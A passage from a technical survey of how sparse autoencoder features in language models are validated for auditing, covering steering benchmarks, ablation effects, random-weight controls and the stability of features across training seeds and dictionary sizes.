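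The dispute is partly about words. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which keeps the word "illusion" and adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. An auditor wants to know what the model does when nobody edits it, so an effect that depends on a dormant pathway is misleading whatever it is called. SAE features are less exposed to this problem because SAE training does not select directions for their effect on the output. But an auditor who steers with thousands of features and keeps the one with the most striking result is running the same kind of search. One safeguard is to ablate that feature on texts where the model shows the behaviour without steering, and check whether the behaviour weakens.

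### Input features and output features

Many features respond to something in the text without directly promoting anything in the output. Arad and colleagues scored these two roles separately. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary words that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the highest-ranked word on the list became.

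One feature in an early layer of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature in a late layer had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Across 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores were typical of late layers. Few features scored highly on both.

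Most labels describe the inputs that activate a feature. Arad and colleagues cite earlier work, including Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), that found a feature's activations need not match its effect on the output. An auditor who plans to suppress a feature needs a label for that effect more than a label for its inputs. The output score is a quick way to find features whose effects are easy to label, but it can miss others. Features in middle layers mostly scored low on both measures, as one would expect of features that act through later computations and not directly on the next word.

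AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether steering achieves anything useful. A language model follows an instruction while researchers steer it towards a concept, and a second model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, $3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)$, which punishes imbalance. An answer rated 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2, and one full of the concept but unreadable gets about zero. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

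| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues reran them | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

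Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from choosing features by output score. That is the gain over AxBench's figures. The gain over their own rerun without selection is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The last row also averages only over features that passed the filter, while the other methods had to handle every concept. Even so, choosing features by their effects clearly helps, and SAE steering does much better than AxBench first suggested, though still only about half as well as prompting the model for the concept.

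SAEs with more interpretable features tend to steer better, but the correlation is weak. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a feature's label predicted when it fired, and scored steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the more predictive labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in the least sparse.

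This correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't measure how well an individual feature's label predicts its effect. The team then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. These steered 52.5% better on average than features chosen by output score, and among them the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. An auditor therefore has no reason to expect the best-labelled features to be the ones that control behaviour.

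### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

Steering towards "hair" is a loose test, because many different edits could make a model mention hair. RAVEL, a benchmark from 2024, is stricter. Given "The city of Paris is located in the country of", a model should answer "France". The researcher copies the values of a set of features from a run on Tokyo into the run on Paris. The edit succeeds if the model now answers "Japan" but still gives the right language and continent for Paris. A feature set that changes all three has captured "Tokyo" in general, or a bundle of related facts, rather than the country alone.

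Hoang and colleagues used RAVEL to find features involved in recalling a city's country. In three types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features, they searched for the smallest set of features needed for the edit. The search selected 2,828 features in one SAE, 3,654 in another and 12,900 in the third, about a fifth of the dictionary. Some of these features may contribute very little, but an auditor probably shouldn't expect a single "country" feature to control the answer for every city. Passing such an editing test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SAEs with frozen random parts have performed comparably to trained ones, as discussed in the next section.

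### One feature in many contexts

An auditor who has seen a feature's effect on a few prompts will want to know whether it has the same effect on others. Hoang and colleagues mainly studied this question. They compared the fact-like features from RAVEL with features from tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. In one task, a string of random words appears twice and the model has to copy the word that followed it the first time. In another, the prompt gives rules about invented words, such as that every "storpist" is a "stopin", and the model has to complete them. A third assigns labels to groups of trigger words, and a fourth asks for translations, which draw on both the prompt and the model's vocabulary. For these tasks, the team chose features active on at least 90% of the examples, which gave between 4 and 78 features per task and SAE.

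The model needs the features for the labelling task. In one SAE, ablating all nine of them together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

The team then ablated each feature alone, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the logits changed each time. Averaging the cosine similarity between every pair of effects gives a measure of agreement:

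$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\!\left(\Delta_j^{(i)}, \Delta_j^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of contexts. The measure is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, near 0 if the directions are unrelated, and negative if they tend to oppose one another.

Suppose a feature helps a model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and an auditor tracks the logit of "apple" minus the logit of "car". When the word to copy is "apple", removing the feature lowers this difference by 2. When it is "car", removing the feature raises the difference by 2. The average effect is zero, so the auditor might conclude that the model doesn't use the feature. But each removal divides the odds of the right word relative to the other by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With a hundred different words to copy, the effect would be even harder to see. If each removal lowered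 only the right word's logit by 2, the average change for any one word would be 0.02.

In the experiments, a feature's effects rarely pointed in one direction across contexts. Among 10,632 fact-like features with enough usable contexts, only 25 had effects that consistently did so. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Removing a "France" feature might raise the logits of other countries in one sentence and affect words about language in another. Among 239 features from the prompt-based tasks, only three had effects in a single direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. The effects of the other 233 were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the team tested. Only 14 cases were exact reversals like the one between "apple" and "car", all among the fact-like features.

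The difference between the two groups makes sense, since a feature that helps with copying has to promote whatever word the prompt contains. But the team chose one group by what an edit did and the other by how often the features fired, so the selection method could explain some of the difference. All the features also came from one layer of one small model.

Averaging signed effects can hide a feature that affects the output every time, because positive and negative effects cancel. An auditor should therefore record the size of the effect in each context and whether it helped or harmed the correct answer there. For the same reason, a fixed push along a feature's direction will often fail to control an operation such as copying, even if the model depends on the feature to perform it.

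### A matching direction that never fires

Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so it is hard to tell whether a weak causal effect means that the SAE has learned the wrong ones. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by using a small artificial model that had to fit 32 concepts into 8 dimensions. The model represented 22 of the concepts well and did not represent the other 10. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true one. He then presented each concept alone, ablated the matching feature, and compared the change in that concept's output with the average change in the other concepts' outputs.

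In a well-trained SAE, all 22 concepts had a matching feature, and the median ablation changed its target about 134 times as much as the other concepts. But two of the matching features never fired when their concept was present, so ablating them did nothing at all. In a deliberately poor SAE, this happened with 3 of 18. (Bal's abstract gives a figure of 77%, from an earlier run. That figure counts the best match for every concept, and few of those matches can have reached the 0.90 bar.)

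Both directions that failed in the well-trained SAE matched at more than 0.999, so inaccurate directions don't explain the failures. The model had stored some pairs of concepts as opposite ends of the same line, and the SAE had learned one feature for each line. An SAE feature cannot have a negative strength, so each feature fired for the concept at one end and stayed off for the other. All five failures across the two SAEs happened this way.

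Steering still worked on these features. When Bal steered backwards along a feature's direction, the concept at that end appeared in the output, and the effect on it was at least 143 times as large as on the other concepts. So an auditor could steer with such a feature, find a strong and specific effect, and then use it as a detector that would never activate. A stricter comparison that accounted for sign would not have counted these as matches, but the SAE would then have had no feature for those concepts, which would not help an auditor detect them either.

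Bal's numbers come from single training runs of a tiny model and should not be used as estimates for large ones. A check on GPT-2, which used a looser threshold of 0.5, found one non-firing feature among seven matches. Ablation and steering test different uses of a feature in large models too. A feature meant as a detector should fire when the concept is present, and a feature meant for control should have the right effect when someone steers with it.

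### Predicting effects from geometry

Testing every feature in a large dictionary by steering would take a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Khan and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between each feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours, then found the smallest steering strength that raised a model's rate of refusing requests by ten percentage points. Features more similar to their neighbours tended to need less steering strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 in a layer of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B.

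Their explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, adding $\alpha$ of one also adds about $\alpha c$ of the other. Steering a crowded feature therefore pushes its neighbours too, and if they also promote refusal, the model reaches the threshold sooner.

The same overlap could cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured them for 300 features in each of four models. In GPT-2, steering with a more crowded feature tended to disturb more features in a later layer (rank correlation 0.47). Duan also used crowding and related measures to predict which GPT-2 features would steer cleanly. On new texts, those features had more consistent effects than those predicted to steer messily, and about 13% fewer side effects for the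 same overall effect. But the best predictor varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overall size of a feature's direct effect on the vocabulary predicted side effects better than crowding did, and in Gemma 2 2B all the predictions were weaker.

Geometry can help an auditor decide which features to test first, but the rule must be refitted for each model and SAE. The work on crowding also suggests caution about features that are easy to steer with. If steering a feature slightly makes a model refuse, neighbouring features may be causing part of the effect, so the result is weaker evidence of what that feature represents than it appears.

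### Why a real effect does not prove the label

A well-controlled ablation shows that the model's output depends on the feature in the texts tested. Steering shows that changing the feature by a given amount is enough to change the output in a certain way. Both results would be the same whatever the feature was called, so neither can show that its name is right.

Suppose a feature labelled "legal text" fires on contracts, and ablating it makes the model continue them in plainer language. This shows that the feature affects the output and is consistent with the label, but it would also happen if the feature stood for formal writing in general. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs texts for which the labels lead to different predictions. If ablating the feature also makes a formal wedding invitation more casual, "formal writing" is the better label. If the feature stays off for the invitation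 but ablating it changes how the model continues a chatty message about a lawsuit, "legal text" still fits.

Testing a label therefore means using it to predict how an edit will change the output, then making the edit. Makelov and colleagues built a test of this kind for sentences like the one about Mary and John. They scored how well each feature's firing matched a known property of the sentence, such as which name was the right answer. They then edited only the features whose descriptions matched that property, to see whether the model would behave as if the property had changed. This is practical because the sentences have few relevant properties and researchers had already worked out how GPT-2 uses them. For a concept like deception, the auditor would first have to decide what the model should do differently after the edit if the label were right, and which honest behaviours should stay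 the same.

Mistakes can be especially informative. Suppose the "legal text" feature fires on a recipe, the model continues the recipe with legal clauses and definitions, and ablating the feature brings back the cooking instructions. The later layers were then processing the recipe as legal text. Harding requires that a representation be capable of this kind of error. If ablation changes only the tone, that supports labeling the feature "formal writing" instead.

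## Would random features pass the same tests?

If random features pass a test as often as learned ones, passing it is no evidence that an SAE has found anything. Suppose 90 of 100 learned features pass a test, and so do 87 of 100 features with random parts. Passing then raises the odds that a feature is a learned one by a factor of 90/87, or about 1.03. If only five random features had passed, the factor would be 18. Researchers call this comparison a random control.

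Researchers have randomised either the language model's weights or part of the SAE. Randomising the model's weights removes what the model learned, so if its features still pass a test, the test must be measuring something else. Randomising part of the SAE while leaving the trained model alone shows how much a score depends on what the SAE learned.

### Features from models that have learned nothing

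Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions. The first had Pythia's initial, untrained weights. The second replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the network. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. They also fed the trained models meaningless input by giving each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

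They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the meaningless input were close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores for a random GPT-2, but the model's features did not reappear when researchers retrained the SAE. The next section covers this retraining test.

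One feature from a fully randomised Pythia fired most strongly on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and "Stark Raving Solutions". Its label described people or entities with authority over something, but the passages share only the token "Stark".

A random network can have such a feature because it treats every "Stark" in the same way. The token always enters with the same numbers, and the network always applies the same random operations to them. If an activation is a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ with strengths $z_i$, multiplying it by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

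$$W\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

The strengths stay the same when the directions change, so if few directions were active before, few are active afterwards. Text is sparse in this sense because any particular word is rare. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Stark" in a random network, and a feature that fires on one token is very easy to label.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which this equation leaves out. In experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve sparse structure and may even add some, but they leave open which effect matters more. The meaningless input fits the explanation in either case, because label scores collapse when a token has no consistent numbers, even though the model is fully trained.

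### What does separate trained from random models

Trained models have many single-token features too, so an average label score mostly reflects features that any network would have. A participant in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made this objection and pointed out that Anthropic had run the same control on a one-layer model in 2023. Anthropic's researchers found many single-token features in the random model but could not make much sense of the others.

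Heap and colleagues measured this difference directly. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and worked out what share $p_t$ of its activation fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

which is 0 for a feature that fires only on "Stark" and 3 for one that fires equally on eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

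The features from meaningless input had the highest entropy, so high entropy isn't enough by itself. But some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high label score, meaning they fired on many different tokens and a short description still predicted where they fired. In the random models, label scores fell as entropy rose. An auditor interested in "deception" would want a feature that is high on both measures, since deception is not a single word.

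Probing also distinguishes the trained model from the random one. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a test in which researchers choose the feature that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, then train a probe on that feature alone. SAEs from a trained Pythia model with a billion parameters did much better on this test than SAEs from the same model with its initial random weights, though their label scores were only slightly higher. A probe on the whole activation, with no SAE, was right 94% of the time on the trained model and 84% on the random one. The condition of use matters because even a random network carries a good deal of information about its text.

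The random model scored higher on another of the benchmark's tests, which measures how much an edit reduces a probe's accuracy. The random model's probes start from a much lower accuracy, so the scores aren't comparable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that this test and a related one fail several reliability checks even when researchers use them only to compare SAEs, as intended.

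### Good reconstruction without the true directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true concepts they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the concepts and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

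When every concept was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the concepts. One of them, BatchTopK, which picks the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 concepts. The ordinary TopK design recovered 99.9% of them.

The team then made some concepts far more common than others, as they are in real text. The most common appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8% of concepts made up about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE could reconstruct most of the data without learning the rare ones.

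That is worrying for audits, because the concepts an auditor cares about may well be rare in the SAE's training text. The 71% is also similar to the 65% or more that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained. But the artificial concepts occurred independently, unlike those in real text, so the recovery rates are not estimates for a real model. The failure also depends on the SAE's design, since TopK did better than the others. TopK was again the best of the four on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial concepts are correlated.

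### Freezing part of the SAE

In their second study, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions of each on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In the frozen-decoder version, every feature keeps its random starting direction, and the encoder learns when to activate it. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or higher. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder vectors that determine what activates each feature stay random, while the SAE learns the activation thresholds and the decoder directions.

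The restricted SAEs came surprisingly close. Their label scores reached 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, on a test where guessing gives 0.50. They reached 0.69 against 0.72 on single-feature probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL's fact-editing test. These are the averages for the BatchTopK design in layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 features active per token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | RAVEL editing |
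|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline figures for probing and editing come from different controls. The frozen decoder nearly matched the ordinary SAE on probing but did much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. It is fair to judge a single test by whichever control does best on it, because one random SAE that passes is enough to discredit the test. But no control matched the ordinary SAE on every test, so passing several tests together is better evidence than passing one.

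"Match" also overstates how close some of these results are. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times and made 30 comparisons per test across layers, models and designs. The ordinary SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 for single-feature probing and 20 for editing.

### What the scores would be with no useful features

SAEBench reports a probing score of about 0.65 for probes that read raw coordinates of the activation at the same layer, without any SAE. The soft-frozen decoder and the frozen encoder did about as well as this baseline, and the ordinary SAE, at 0.72, beat it by only 0.07.

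RAVEL also has a high floor. Its score is the average of how often an edit changes the target fact and how often it preserves the others, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. In the two other layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, one in each model, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the controls 0.48 to 0.52. One control in Llama had failed to train and explained none of the variance, yet still scored 0.485. The test can't distinguish good features from bad ones in those layers, so the close scores are weak evidence about SAEs.

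In layer 12 of Gemma, where editing does work, the frozen decoder's score of 0.554 is not far above that floor. So completely random directions mostly failed the editing test, and the evidence against that test comes mainly from the soft-frozen decoder.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that soft-frozen directions are too restricted to find real concepts. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 directions being able to reach a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$. That applies to reaching it exactly. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. If $\mathbf{r}$ is a random starting direction and $\mathbf{t}$ is a concept at right angles to it, the SAE is allowed to learn

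$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

A soft-frozen feature can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept, about 29 times the typical value for a random direction, so it can learn quite a lot.

The team also tried a tighter limit, a minimum similarity of 0.95. By the same calculation, a direction could then reach a similarity of at most 0.31 with the concept, yet the editing score fell only to 0.681. When the directions could not move at all, it fell to 0.562. This suggests that letting the directions move even slightly helps, although other differences between the SAEs could contribute to the gap.

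Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen control because, after a tenth of its training, an ordinary SAE's reconstruction had nearly stopped improving while its directions were still close to their starting points. The directions may well keep moving after that. Noël (2026) reports in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that unrestricted directions had a final cosine similarity of 0.231 with their starting points.

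The controls may also succeed by luck, since a huge dictionary might contain some random directions near useful ones. Close matches are very unlikely if the directions are uniformly random, because the one nearest a given concept, out of 73,728, would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09. Directions drawn to match the spread of real activations, like the frozen decoder's in the table, may come closer. Weak matches also help the controls when a test picks the best feature from the whole dictionary, as probing does. Korznikov and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust probing scores.

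It cannot explain the label scores, which came from features picked at random. A simpler explanation is that label scores depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder can still learn with either kind of frozen decoder. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. So label scores detect random firing, but a feature can score well even if its direction is almost arbitrary.

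Some tests separate frozen SAEs from ordinary ones. Shi and colleagues point out that frozen decoders did markedly worse on the test Makelov and colleagues built from sentences like the one about Mary and John. Ablation gives a less decisive result. In Noël's comparisons, a trained SAE beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by only 1.19. Noël also found that choices such as whether to adjust for the size of the edit can reverse the result of a comparison, so a factor of 1.19 is weak evidence.

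### Choosing a control

Before relying on a label score of 0.9, an auditor should run the same test on a random control and check how many of its features score at least that high. If 40% do, a "deception" feature with that score is unremarkable, even if the average scores for learned and control features are far apart. Running the control is practical for a small open model, since each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design.

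A badly chosen control can make learned features look better or worse than they are. Random directions are active on about half of all tokens unless something makes them sparse. *SAE-Audit* (2026) describes the problem this causes when testing whether features fire on passages written to fit their labels. Random directions and neurons passed 36% to 66% of the time even when the passages were written for a different feature's label, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features. A fair control should therefore fire about as rarely as the feature it is compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares an SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity, and finds that the learned features are still better at matching related entries in biomedical databases.

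Edits need a different control, because a direction chosen uniformly at random may point away from anything the model normally produces and could disrupt the output for that reason alone. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) therefore also replaces a feature's direction with those of 20 other features from the same dictionary, keeping the size and position of the edit the same. The position matters because researchers usually measure a feature's effect on the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. In Noël's experiments on Gemma, only 13.9% of features fired most strongly on the same token in two SAEs that started from the same random directions. Comparing a learned SAE with a random one on different tokens would confuse differences in feature quality with differences in the text.

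Other learned features are also the right control for a label. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether features from small Pythia models fire unusually often just before a particular token. Random directions and three other kinds of empty feature all failed this input-side test, so the test is good by the standard of a random control. The researchers then ablated 405 features that had passed. For 45% of them, ablation made the model worse specifically at predicting the feature's own token, compared with 0.5% for control features that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with other tokens.

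Passing the ablation test is therefore strong evidence for a feature, but more than half of the features that had beaten the random controls failed it. Some of these failures may be due to flaws in the test. In the smaller of the two models, the test detected 90% of the directions that the researchers had built to affect the token, but in the larger model those directions often had the wrong effect. A second test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the features, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

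## Would another training run or a larger dictionary find the same feature?

A random control shows whether a test can distinguish learned features from arbitrary ones, but a learned feature can still be partly an accident of training. Every SAE starts from random numbers, and whoever trains it chooses how many features it will have. An auditor might find a "deception" feature, retrain the SAE from another seed and find nothing like it. The feature may have been an artefact, the second SAE may have missed something real, or the two SAEs may describe the same activity with different directions.

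### How researchers match features

Features come out of training in no particular order, so feature 500 in one SAE has nothing to do with feature 500 in another. Researchers pair them by direction, using the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}$$

which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest method gives each feature its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same one. One-to-one matching allows each counterpart only one partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm can find.

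Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.95 to B1 and 0.20 to B2, while A2 has 0.80 to B1 and 0.10 to B2. Matching each feature to its nearest counterpart pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so both seem to have reappeared. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because that gives a higher total similarity (0.95 + 0.10) than the alternative (0.20 + 0.80), and A2 now seems to be missing. The choice of method rarely matters in practice. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared the two on GPT-2 and found that the sets of matched features overlapped by about 98%.

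Most studies count a pair as the same feature if its similarity is at least 0.7. Chance almost never produces a similarity that high. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair reached 0.7. But the threshold is lenient for calling two features literally the same, because directions with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and only about half of each one's squared length lies along the other.

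### The same data with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of a small Pythia model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

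Some of the unshared features were interpretable. Features that appeared in more runs had better label scores on average, but one feature with no real counterpart had a label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and that label scored 0.865. The feature's assigned partner had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the share was falling slowly enough to suggest that it would level off above zero. An auditor who searches one dictionary will therefore probably miss some interpretable features that another run would have found.

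How much features depend on the seed also varies with the SAE's design, but studies conflict on which designs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs were less stable than SAEs trained with a penalty on firing. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Position*, which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritise consistent features. They measured the average similarity over all one-to-one pairs of features, which reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia. This average includes features that hardly ever fire, and their penalty-trained SAEs had many of these. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose suggested that different numbers of dead features could explain part of the conflict.

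A dictionary with a high stability figure can also capture less of the model's activity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an SAE trained with the penalty had far more stable features than a TopK SAE with about as many features firing per token, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

### What a larger dictionary changes

Changing the number of features in an SAE can affect which features it finds, even if the results at each size are perfectly stable across seeds. One such change is feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier example, a feature for base64, which is a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into features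 for letters, digits and encoded text.

Splitting would be fairly harmless if larger dictionaries only divided up what smaller ones had already found. To check, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. The reconstruction improved if the new feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and got worse if that information was already there and was now counted twice. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction.

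This was true of 657 features in a comparison of two GPT-2 SAEs, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. One of these features fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. On texts where it fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something about these texts, so the feature's absence from it is no reason to think the feature is an artefact.

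Larger dictionaries also combine concepts into single features, as with "French legal text" in the first section. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with six features can give each colour and each shape its own feature. An SAE with nine can instead give each combination its own feature, so a blue square activates one feature instead of two.

Leask and colleagues found signs that an SAE's features can be broken into parts. They trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature SAE instead of on activations, and it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, they showed a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features they came from. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.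 The breakdown is partial, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

A larger dictionary might replace a "deception" feature with separate features for phishing, bluffing and false alibis, so an auditor should check whether some group of features covers the same texts rather than look for an identical feature. Leask and colleagues think no single dictionary size is correct and recommend trying several for the task at hand.

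Dictionary size can also affect stability across seeds, but inconsistently. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in larger dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, quadrupling the dictionary to about 66,000 features barely changed the share of stable features in the middle of GPT-2, but in one Pythia layer it raised the share of features that almost never reappear from 6% to 47%.

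### Retraining one SAE 95 times

Comparing two runs shows that a feature is missing from one of them, but not how often it would be missing. For its main experiment, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. The researchers took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

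$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if SAE $k$ has a close enough feature and 0 if it doesn't. The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a feature stable if this probability was at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the other runs, and unstable if it was at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of the features in this set-up were stable and 10% were unstable.

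Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Unstable features tended to have labels such as words starting with "Tor" or containing "cran", while stable features tended to have labels such as "no longer" and similar negations, or words for uncertain and hypothetical situations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the unstable features' labels and 11% of the stable ones'. GPT-5 could guess with 88% accuracy whether a feature was stable from its label alone.

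The researchers ablated features of both kinds to see how much each group mattered, removing four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features fire less often and less strongly. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word, so rarity alone doesn't explain the gap. But the measurement averages over many features and ordinary text, so it could easily miss an unstable feature that matters a great deal in a few unusual texts.

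With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, after ten billion tokens. Unlike label scores, stability also distinguishes the trained GPT-2 from the random one in the previous section.

### Different features in the same space

Two runs can learn features that don't match and still reconstruct the same structure. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE could reconstruct the circle with three directions 120 degrees apart, because every point on it lies between two of them and is a sum of the two with positive strengths. Another run might learn three directions halfway between the first three. Each feature would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would match at a threshold of 0.7. Both SAEs would still reconstruct the circle perfectly.

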